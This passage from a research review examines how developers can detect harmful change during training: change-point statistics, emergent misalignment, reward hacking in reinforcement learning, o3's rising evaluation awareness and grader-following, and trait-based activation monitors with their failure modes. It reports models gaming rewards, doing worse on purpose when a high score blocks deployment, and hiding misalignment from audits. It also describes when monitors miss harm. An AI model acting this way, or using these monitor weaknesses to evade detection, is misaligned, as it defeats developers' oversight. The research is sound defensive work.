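A different approach is to look for sudden changes and ignore gradual ones. Romano (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, presents DeCAFS, an algorithm that divides the movement of a signal into three parts:

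- a level that wanders by small random steps
- noise in which each reading partly carries over the previous deviation
- occasional jumps.

Methods that assume a constant level and independent noise can report far too many jumps in such data.

DeCAFS could help locate a sudden change in a signal that also drifts, but a harmful change is much harder to find if it develops slowly. If the level normally wanders by 0.1 standard deviations per reading, a jump of 1 standard deviation is ten times a normal step. A rise of the same size spread over 100 readings is no more than the level would typically wander by chance. A jump can also occur because the model has suddenly learned a useful skill.

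### Assumptions that a training run breaks

The basic delay formula assumes independent readings. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension to correlated readings, in which the detector compares each reading with the value predicted from earlier ones. The guarantee still holds, but the delay grows because each reading adds less new evidence. If each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation, detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 55 readings instead of 18. The developer also has to model the correlation correctly, and the correlation may change during the run.

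Many of the guarantees also assume a known healthy distribution. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, remove this assumption by estimating the signal's level twice, once forwards from the first reading and once backwards from the latest. The detector raises an alarm when the two estimates no longer agree. But it can't detect a change that happened before it had collected enough healthy readings. If the change comes right after the first reading, the data look the same as if nothing had changed.

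We calculate that the guarantee for one of their detectors requires 97 healthy readings, given a 0.1% risk of ever raising a false alarm and a shift of one standard deviation. That is more than the K2 Team's 68 checkpoints. A reference trajectory from comparable healthy runs can supply the missing information.

Finally, most of these methods allow for very few changes. Chen and colleagues consider one change, as do Warner and Fellouris, while Lau and Tay consider one of each kind. But during training, a model can learn several skills while its data and learning rate change. Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because if any subset of 20 signals can change, there are over a million possibilities. The min-CuSum's threshold would have to rise by about 14, which would add 28 readings to the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift, and updating a million CUSUMs after every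 reading would take a lot of computation.

### When learning and harm look the same

Even if a training run met all these assumptions, detection could still be impossible. If learning and harm change the distribution of every measured signal in exactly the same way, any set of readings is equally probable in both cases, so any rule based on those readings raises an alarm equally often in both. A rule that catches 90% of harmful runs also gives a false alarm on 90% of the healthy runs in which learning causes the same shift. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't help, so the developer would need to measure a different signal.

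The effects of learning and harm will usually overlap only partly. Suppose a developer tracks two signals, A and B, each with independent normal noise and a standard deviation of 1. Learning moves only A, by an unknown amount. Harm moves the pair by one standard deviation in total, in a direction 30 degrees away from learning, which raises A by 0.87 and B by 0.5.

Learning alone could have caused the rise in A, so only the rise of 0.5 in B counts as evidence of harm. That rise has a $D$ of 0.125, so at one false alarm per 10,000 readings, detection takes about 74 readings instead of 18.

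In general, only the part of the harmful shift that is perpendicular to the learning direction counts. If the harmful shift has length $\delta$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with that direction, the perpendicular part is $\delta\sin\theta$, and the shortest delay is about

$$\frac{2\ln\gamma}{\delta^2\sin^2\theta}$$

| Angle between harm and learning | Readings to detect harm |
|---|---|
| 90° | 18 |
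| 60° | 25 |
| 45° | 37 |
| 30° | 74 |
| 10° | 610 |
| 0° | Never |

*For a harmful shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 10,000 readings.*

The same calculation works when learning moves both signals. For example, if learning always raises A and B equally, their difference stays the same, and the developer can run a CUSUM on that difference. If the noise in the two signals is correlated, the developer must first rescale and combine the signals to make the noise uncorrelated, because doing so changes the angles.

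The figures in the table are for the case where learning can move the signals by any amount. A reference trajectory narrows that range, so a rise in A can again be evidence of harmful change if it is larger than learning would produce. If the developer knew the exact effect of learning at every step, detection would take 18 readings at any angle, even 0 degrees. Any uncertainty about that effect makes detection harder at small angles.

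Measuring more signals can also help. Suppose learning moves 20 signals in three independent patterns, each of unknown size. That leaves 17 dimensions that learning doesn't affect. A harmful shift in a random direction would on average keep 85% of its squared length in those dimensions, and the detection delay would be about 22 readings. With only four signals, it would keep 25%, and the delay would be about 74. But harm that comes from training may not point in a random direction, since the updates that teach a model its task can also teach it to cheat. Developers therefore have to measure the angle between harmful shifts and the learning patterns in real models.

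## Do harmful shifts look different from ordinary learning?

Experiments on real training runs have mostly tested whether harm arrives suddenly, moves the model in a different direction from ordinary learning, or grows while capability doesn't. These ideas are simpler than the angle between harm and learning, and each holds in some runs but not in others. Comparing several signals, or one signal under different conditions, has been more informative than examining the shape of a single curve.

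### Does harm arrive suddenly?

Emergent misalignment sometimes looks different from ordinary learning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A direction that produces misalignment emerged in the added weights within a narrow window of training steps, and the models' behaviour changed too. Arnold and Lörch found that the change in behaviour came well after a peak in the gradient norm, so the peak might serve as an early warning.

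Reward hacking can cause a similar jump. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a model that Anthropic trained on real coding environments. When the model learned to hack, its scores rose sharply on all of Anthropic's misalignment evaluations.

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt described abrupt reward hacking in 2022, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They made reinforcement learning agents more capable, for example by using larger networks or training for longer. At a certain capability level, some agents switched to a strategy that earned more of the flawed reward but much less of what the designers wanted. Many of their comparisons were between separately trained agents, so such a jump may not appear within a single run.

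But useful abilities also arrive suddenly. In 2022, Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a small model memorises its arithmetic examples and, long afterwards, abruptly starts to solve new ones. That same year, Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern by looking up what followed it last time. Language models form them in a short period early in pre-training, when their ability to learn from examples in a prompt also improves sharply.

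Truong, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) have since derived a statistic that gives advance warning of some abrupt transitions. The warning could precede a useful skill as easily as a harmful one, so a developer could use it to decide when to test the model, but not whether to stop the run.

A jump can also come from how researchers score answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 10, and their mean falls steadily by 10 points every 100 steps.

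| Step | Mean rating | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0% |
| 300 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 50 | 2% |
| 500 | 40 | 16% |
| 600 | 30 | 50% |
| 700 | 20 | 84% |

The misalignment rate stays near zero for more than half of the run and then rises sharply, even though the model gets worse at a constant pace. A detector that tracked the mean rating could have caught the decline hundreds of steps earlier.

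Rao and colleagues also cast doubt on the gradient norm as a warning sign. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment appeared, but the norm's only notable spike within a phase, near step 200, didn't match it. The norm also jumped at about steps 700 and 1,400, when the researchers switched the data, and was lower during training on sound advice. In this experiment, it mostly reflected the training data. Developers can't rely on the norm as a warning, though it may still work elsewhere, since the researchers tested only one base model.

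The model's apparent recovery was also misleading. Just 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### Harms that build slowly

Some harms develop only gradually. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In this kind of training, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights. Because of small numerical differences, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. This mismatch grew over hundreds of steps, while entropy fell. A correction that slowed the mismatch's growth also improved the model's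 scores on test problems.

The mismatch is a fault in the training, and it doesn't make a model deceptive. But the two programs should agree no matter how much the model has learned, so a developer knows the healthy value in advance and can use a fixed limit. This property would be very useful in a safety signal.

Emergent misalignment can also return slowly after a developer has suppressed it. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining certain internal features kept misalignment low for one pass through the training data, but it re-emerged as training continued, so a developer who stopped testing after the first pass would have missed it.

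### What changes first in fine-tuning?

The order in which signals change may be more informative than how fast they change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and trained a matched control for each model on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds.

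Misalignment appeared in seven runs in total. On average, the models in these runs had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint at which their alignment was still statistically indistinguishable from their twins'. A developer would therefore have a chance to stop training after the model had learned most of the task but before the harm appeared.

The timing varied, though, across runs of about 40 steps. The last safe checkpoint came at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds, but at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other for Qwen3-235B. A small gap between the twins could also have opened earlier without reaching statistical significance.

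According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch saw a similar order, in which style and persona changed first and alignment degraded last. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, so a measure of total change would mostly track style.

Another possible warning is that a model starts making up facts before it gives malicious answers. In *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and mathematical data, each in a clean version and two harmful ones, and tested it every two steps. On the harmful medical data, the model began making up facts by step 2 and giving malicious answers at steps 14 to 16. Both behaviours stayed near zero in the clean runs.

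The reported lead time is 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. That is about three times the gap between the two onsets, so it was probably measured between later points on the curves, such as the peaks. A developer who wanted to act before the first malicious answers would have had only 12 to 14 steps.

In mathematics, too, a rise in made-up facts did not predict malicious answers. The score for making up facts rose above 60 out of 100, but malicious answers stayed close to zero. Making up facts is still harmful in itself.

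In the medical runs, malicious answers appeared in the first 3% to 4% of training, much earlier than with insecure code. Park and colleagues didn't report how much of the medical task the model had learned by then, so task learning and malicious answers may still have come in the same order in both. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from learning the task in medical fine-tuning than in code.

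### Early signs of collapse in reinforcement learning

When a reinforcement learning run collapses, reward can be one of the last signals to change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the number of turns the model took per attempt became erratic about 15 training steps before reward fell. Reward measures only the outcome of an attempt, so it can miss changes in how the model works that show up in the number of turns.

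*What Broke & Why* suggests treating 1.5 times the baseline number of turns as a warning, though it lets developers tune the exact multiple. A model that is learning to handle longer tasks could exceed that threshold in a healthy run.

A combination of signals can avoid some of these false alarms. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn an extra reward for accurate predictions. An agent can collect this reward by behaving predictably instead of doing its task. The paper's warning rule requires three things at once:

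- entropy has fallen
- the prediction score is at least 0.95
- attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length.

Entropy often falls in healthy runs, and predictions should improve with learning, so neither change alone would be a good alarm. The researchers chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule to three others. It gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps before those runs collapsed, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Three collapses of one kind are too few to show how well the rule would work elsewhere.

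An early warning was valuable here because the researchers couldn't reverse a collapse. They continued training for 120 steps and, in another run, gradually removed the prediction reward, but neither helped. Entropy rose again after each collapse, so a developer who looked only at entropy might have thought the run had recovered.

### Does harm move the weights in a different direction?

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with and without a loophole. They subtracted the starting weights from those at steps 20 and 80, and found the main direction of change in each part of the model. They then compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

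In the clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 in nearly every part of the model. In the reward-hacking run, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to angles of about 37 and 53 degrees, so the clean run also changed direction quite a lot. The total change at step 80 includes the change from the first 20 steps, which tends to raise the similarity in both runs, so the later updates may have turned by more than these angles.

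This is preliminary evidence from one small model and one loophole. It also doesn't show a clear early warning, because ordinary training pushed the flawed reward close to its maximum within about 50 steps, so the model had probably learned to hack well before step 80. Each run is compared only with its own earlier direction, so a low similarity shows that the run changed direction but not whether the change was harmful.

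Deng, Huang and colleagues tested the direction more directly in a second experiment. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

With a single direction per weight matrix, the flawed reward hadn't reached its usual high level after 400 steps. After two passes through the data, the model's reward on problems without the loophole was 0.51, compared with zero for ordinary training. Discarding part of each update also makes the updates smaller, which may explain some of the delay. But useful learning continued, so hacking in this case seems to have depended on directions that weren't necessary for useful learning.

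Other experiments show that a turn alone is poor evidence of harm. Rao and colleagues measured how sharply the added LoRA weights changed course over ten-step windows. They found a spike at step 200 that didn't match the misalignment rate. In later phases, the weights swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activations substantially, so the size of the change isn't enough to identify a harmful run either. But a profile of seven traits still separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

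### Does harm rise while capability does not?

In some runs, harm can be distinguished from capability gains. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of its insecure-code task by step 8, before its alignment fell sharply. In the ordinary reinforcement learning run of Deng, Huang and colleagues, reward on loophole-free problems peaked at 0.505, then dropped to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. A developer with access to those problems would have noticed the drop, but the reward used in training looked excellent.

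But a model can also acquire a worrying tendency while it becomes more capable, as OpenAI's o3 did. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training.

They use the term metagaming for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model filling in a survey might consider whether a hidden check will compare its answers. One form of metagaming is awareness of being evaluated, where the model says that a task looks like an alignment test. In o3, this rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks.

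Ordinary learning might explain such a rise in several ways, and the study has a comparison for each.

The rate at which the model mentioned alignment tests stayed at zero on capability evaluations, which consisted of hard engineering tasks. However, metagaming in the broader sense rose on both safety and capability evaluations. A developer who tracked only mentions of alignment tests would have thought that the change was confined to safety evaluations.

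Longer reasoning does not seem to explain all of the rise in metagaming. A model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader, but in one scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

The model seems to have become more inclined to bring up tests rather than better at recognising them. When the researchers showed it transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use, it did not improve significantly over this period.

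**The wording of the prompt does not seem to explain the rise in the model's awareness of being evaluated.** In another scenario, the model takes a quiz and learns that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In a counterfactual version, a score below the threshold blocks it. Both versions state that the quiz is an evaluation, so a general habit of commenting on evaluations should have appeared in both. But awareness of being evaluated rose only in the original version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

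These comparisons make it unlikely that the increase in reasoning about oversight is a side effect of longer or generally more test-focused reasoning. They don't show that the model's behaviour got worse. In the survey scenario, the model first answers questions privately, then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that will deny it upgrades if they seem too power-seeking. The model reasoned more about oversight over training, but its rate of misaligned actions was high from the start and fluctuated with no significant net change.

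In the survey scenario, an alarm based on reasoning would therefore have gone off, but one based on changes in misaligned actions would not have. The reasoning-based alarm is false if the developer has defined harm as misaligned actions, but useful if the developer wants to know whether good behaviour in tests will continue without oversight.

Even comparing a run with a reference trajectory might not reveal the rise in metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased in more recent runs. The rise is therefore less likely to be an accident of one run, but it would also look normal against a trajectory based on those runs.

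The signal was hard to measure consistently because, as training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms, so a keyword list written at the start of training would have missed part of the signal's rise.

### Why the meaning of the trend is disputed

A model can reason about graders without acting on that reasoning, or act on beliefs about them that it never mentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore measured behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They made two copies of each of several checkpoints from a capability run of o3. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.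 The documents for the second copy swapped these preferences.

A model that follows graders will write differently in the two copies, and this difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two authorities against each other and neither was a grader, the difference stayed small and comparatively flat. So training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to every authority.

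The effect extended to honesty. In a test where the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

This evidence makes it harder to dismiss metagaming as mere talk. But the size of the difference also needs a comparison, because a model can show a sizeable difference without being trained to hack. When Højmark and colleagues applied the method to another model, gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 33 percentage points before reward-hacking training and 86 afterwards.

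Researchers still disagree about why o3 followed graders. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives the model a direct instruction and a stray hint that the opposite answer earns a reward. The model followed the hint more often as capability training went on. It sometimes did so even when it was told in the prompt that this would be misaligned, but not when the hint used a word such as "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward".

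In the discussion of these results, one commenter argues that the model must be close to a simple reward-seeker, which pursues only its score on the current task, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid such an obvious hack that could give the plan away. One of the researchers disagrees, saying "we can't tell what it is", because the model's reasoning is so long and convoluted that it fits almost any explanation. A model with a long-term goal might also chase rewards out of habit, because that worked well throughout its training.

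The difference matters for monitoring because a developer can expose a model that only seeks rewards by changing what appears to earn them, but a model with a longer-term goal might behave well in those tests too.

The results after safety training didn't settle the question. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late capability training and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or not to voice its metagaming. In the quiz, both rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

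### Harm that shows on only a few measures

The researchers also checked o3 for the kind of malicious persona that appears in emergent misalignment, and found none. Successful reward hacking in its training environments stayed very rare, so a developer who monitored only those two measures would have seen nothing unusual.

A severely misaligned model can look aligned on many measures too. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 hackable environments. The model became severely misaligned in tests where misbehaviour could earn a high score, but it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader.

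Averaging many measures can hide this sort of harm. Suppose a developer tracks 20 independent measures, and harm raises one of them by three standard deviations. The average rises by only 0.67 of its own standard deviation. A CUSUM on the average, set to give one false alarm per 10,000 readings, would take about 41 readings to detect the change. Twenty separate CUSUMs, with a higher threshold to offset the extra chances of a false alarm, would take about three.

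Separate detectors still can't catch harm that stays constant throughout training. While investigating misbehaviour by several Claude models in 2026, Anthropic found biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning transcripts, where a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify its actions. The rate didn't rise over training, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its environments don't directly reward the behaviour. Anthropic's audits before release hadn't revealed how severe the misalignment was. A fixed ceiling on the rate could have caught the behaviour, but only if Anthropic had thought to set one for it.

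## How well do detectors of harmful training work when tested?

Detectors can recognise harmful training with few errors if the new run resembles the runs used to set them up. In the best-documented test, the detector usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where a behaviour test first showed harm, so it saved computation but gave little extra warning time. When the model, the training method or the starting point changed, the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed rose from 2% to as much as 100%.

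### A monitor built from seven traits

The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built estimates how misaligned a model has become during fine-tuning. It uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The method has four steps:

1. Before training, give the model five instructions that express a trait and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. The difference between the average activations in the two cases, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction $d$.
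2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and average the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model has written anything.
3. Compute how far this average has moved along each direction since the start of training.
4. Use a regressor, a formula fitted on earlier runs, to turn the seven movements into a predicted misalignment rate. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

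If $h_0$ is the average activation at the start and $h_k$ the average at checkpoint $k$, the movement in step 3 is

$$(h_k - h_0) \cdot d$$

Unlike a control chart, this monitor also learns from examples of harm, because the researchers fitted it on runs in which they had measured the misalignment rate at every checkpoint. They fitted a separate regressor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These calibration runs included training on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics.

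Each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions once, and GPT-4o graded the answers for misalignment. The resulting labels are rough because a single answer can change them. If all 72 answers count, the threshold for labeling a checkpoint dangerous is five misaligned answers.

### Results on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues then tested the monitor on 36 runs with three datasets that were absent from its calibration runs. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones. The table compares this monitor with others fitted on the same calibration runs but with different inputs.

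| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the change in weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Training loss is a poor detector of harmful training because it measures how well the model imitates its training data, whether or not the data are harmful. The choice of traits also affects detection. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

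The persona direction, or persona vector, is the difference between a model's average activations when it writes in character, here as an evil assistant, and when it doesn't. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers use such directions to monitor changes in a model's character. During training, the developer tracks how far the model moves along this one direction.

The persona monitor raised many false alarms partly because of its regressor. In the table, it uses a linear regressor, which did better on the calibration data, while the seven-trait monitor uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With a random forest, the persona monitor missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 8.4% of safe ones. With a linear regressor, the seven-trait monitor missed 16.6% and raised false alarms on 21.1%, and it ranked dangerous checkpoints above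 safe ones no more reliably than the persona direction did. The advantage of seven traits therefore seems to depend on a regressor that can use combinations of them.

The test was also narrower than it might seem from its three new datasets. One of them, number sequences meant to cause misalignment, didn't cause it in these models. All the dangerous checkpoints came from training on risky financial advice or subtly wrong professional advice, which both resemble the bad medical advice in the calibration runs. When the researchers left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

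### The same prompts with safe or dangerous answers

A monitor could do well on these datasets just by detecting that a model has changed a lot. To rule this out, Nghiem and colleagues ran a matched experiment with stories about extreme sports. The original answers endorse reckless behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a second answer that takes safety seriously. The researchers then trained each model separately on the reckless and the safe answers to the same 1,000 prompts, using three seeds.

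| Model | Misaligned answers after dangerous training | After safe training | Safe drift as a share of dangerous drift | Predicted rate after dangerous training | After safe training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22.2% | 0% | 72% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | 7.4% | 0.5% | 65% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 26.4% | 0% | about a third | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemma | 21.7% | 0% | about a third | 16.3% | 0.6% |

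Safe training changed Llama 72% as much as dangerous training did, and slightly more than dangerous training changed any of the other three models. A detector that measured only the size of the change could easily have raised a false alarm. But the monitor's predictions were below 6% at the end of every safe run.

Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones (6.2%) and raised false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones (0.9%). It did worse on Qwen, missing 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints. At the end of training, it would have raised an alarm on only one of the three dangerous Qwen runs. All six misses had measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, so one or two different answers out of 72 would have changed the label.

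This is good evidence that the monitor responds to what the training teaches as well as to how much the model changes. But the safe and dangerous answers may differ in style or length, and a difference in length misled researchers in the financial advice experiment described earlier.

Ordinary training can also shift the traits in a way that looks harmful. Across the calibration runs, a single direction, toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation in drift. In Llama and Gemma, even training on ordinary mathematics moved the model in a direction within about 11 degrees of this one. A chart of harmlessness alone could therefore look alarming in a healthy run.

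The smaller movements in other directions helped distinguish harm from learning. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction but had different profiles across the seven traits, and one gave 4.0% misaligned answers while the other gave 29.2%.

### Little early warning

In four of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps.

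The researchers fitted the regressor to predict the current misalignment rate, so a perfect version would have a lead time of zero. A developer who wanted earlier warnings could fit it to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps ahead, although the activations may not contain enough information for that.

The monitor is still useful because it takes less work to run than the behaviour test. It only processes 115 prompts, whereas the behaviour test needs 72 written answers, each graded twice. A developer could run the monitor at every checkpoint and the behaviour test only after an alarm.

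The share of those alarms that would be false depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. In this test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1% were, the same error rates would give about 98 correct alarms and 198 false ones per 10,000 checkpoints, so two-thirds of alarms would be false.

That may be too pessimistic, because all five false alarms in the test came from runs that later crossed 6%. None of the 12 runs that stayed harmless had a false alarm, but with so few runs, the true share of harmless runs that would have one could still be as high as 22%.

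### When the monitor needs recalibration

The error rates rose, often steeply, when conditions differed from those in the calibration runs.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No advice or extreme-sports data in calibration | 68.0% | 7.6% with the sports data restored |
| Qwen with 14 billion parameters | 100% | 16.4% after calibration on its own runs |
| Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters | 0% | Not needed |
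| Training all weights instead of LoRA | about 21.5% | 8.9% with a lower threshold |
| Reworded trait instructions | 8.8% | 4.6% with a lower threshold |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | No reliable setting |

*The lower thresholds are optimistic, because the researchers chose them using the test results.*

The failure in the first row is explained by how a random forest makes predictions. It averages the rates it was fitted on, so its prediction can never exceed the highest of them. Without the advice and sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints above 6%, so an alarm was impossible. The monitor still missed everything on Llama, which had three such checkpoints, but missed only 1.9% on Mistral, which had 65.

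The examples of harm therefore don't have to cover the same subject as the new run, but there must be enough of them. That requirement is a serious limit for a developer worried about a kind of harm that nobody has yet produced on purpose.

In several other cases, the monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones quite well, but the 6% threshold no longer separated them correctly. When training updated all the weights, for example, the drift levelled off within 10 steps instead of about 60, and the regressor's predictions were systematically too low. In the matched experiment, a linear regressor ranked Mistral's checkpoints perfectly but raised false alarms on all 45 safe ones.

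Healthy drift becomes a problem again in longer runs. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main direction flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They then added the step count and the distance per step as inputs, and included a long harmless run in calibration. The new version missed no dangerous checkpoints in long runs on financial advice, and its false alarm rate was at most 2.8% for any model.

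But the new version was sensitive to its alarm threshold, which was set at a 50% estimated probability of danger. At 60%, it would have missed 26% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama, and at 40%, it would have raised false alarms on 25% of harmless checkpoints for Qwen. Measuring more traits helps only when the new run resembles the calibration runs. Using all seven traits with the step count gave worse results for most models, and one such version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

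The monitor fails for a different reason when a model starts out misaligned. It measures movement from the starting point, and such a model may not have to move far. It raised no alarms at any threshold tested, from 5% to 30%. After recalibration, the best compromise was a threshold of about 22%, at which the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 10% of safe ones. Few developers would accept a threshold that allows a fifth of answers to be misaligned.

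### Dating the start of reward hacking

All of these tests used fine-tuning on given answers. In reinforcement learning, it is harder to tell when the harm began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by introducing a flaw themselves.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions. One language model scored each answer against a list of written criteria. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, polite closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers used the total score for training but logged its two parts separately.

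The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers defined the onset of exploitation as the first step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature exceeded thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step for each run. These onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

They then tested whether detectors could find the onset without seeing how the reward was split. A fixed monitor used a language model to check three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, judging each step separately. An investigating agent could search the whole log and run its own analyses. It typically compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it appeared at different steps, and narrowed down the onset.

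| Run | Onset (range across levels) | Agent | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Health, polite phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm | No alarm |
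| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm | No alarm |

The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking grew so gradually that the onset is uncertain by 142 steps. The fixed monitor missed half of the runs and was off by an average of 72 steps in the rest. With access to the scores, its error rose to 100 steps. The agent's dates were also much more consistent across repeated trials on four of the runs, with a typical spread of about 8 steps, compared with about 160 for the fixed monitor without scores.

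The fixed monitor is probably weak because it never compares steps. A friendly closing phrase looks suspicious only once it has spread to nearly all the high-scoring answers. The agent's search procedure also helped. A general coding agent that used the same language model was off by 33 steps on average. Another coding agent, with a different language model, placed the start of the hacking 302 steps too early in one run because it mistook longer answers for hacking.

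An investigating agent can date a harmful change fairly accurately and still misidentify it. In the health run that rewarded polite phrases, the agent's date was only seven steps off, but it described the shortcut as padding answers with commentary about the answers themselves. A developer who changed the reward based on that description might have left the real flaw in place.

The agent's result is harder to apply to a live run. The agent had the complete log, including late answers in which the shortcut was obvious, so its errors measure how well it can reconstruct what happened, not how quickly it would detect hacking during training. Every run in the test also contained hacking, so the test gives no false alarm rate. The two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus could have served as controls, but they were not included. At about five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough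 to use repeatedly during training, but each use would add another chance of a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues also found a possible way to predict when hacking would begin. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On both kinds of question, the model was earliest to exploit the features most strongly correlated with good answers. This evidence comes from six runs, and a developer would need to suspect a particular feature before measuring it.

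### Detecting hacking from activations

An activation monitor doesn't have to wait for a pattern to spread through the log. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* tests one that scores each token as the model writes. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, and separately on ordinary instructions. They then built the monitor in three steps:

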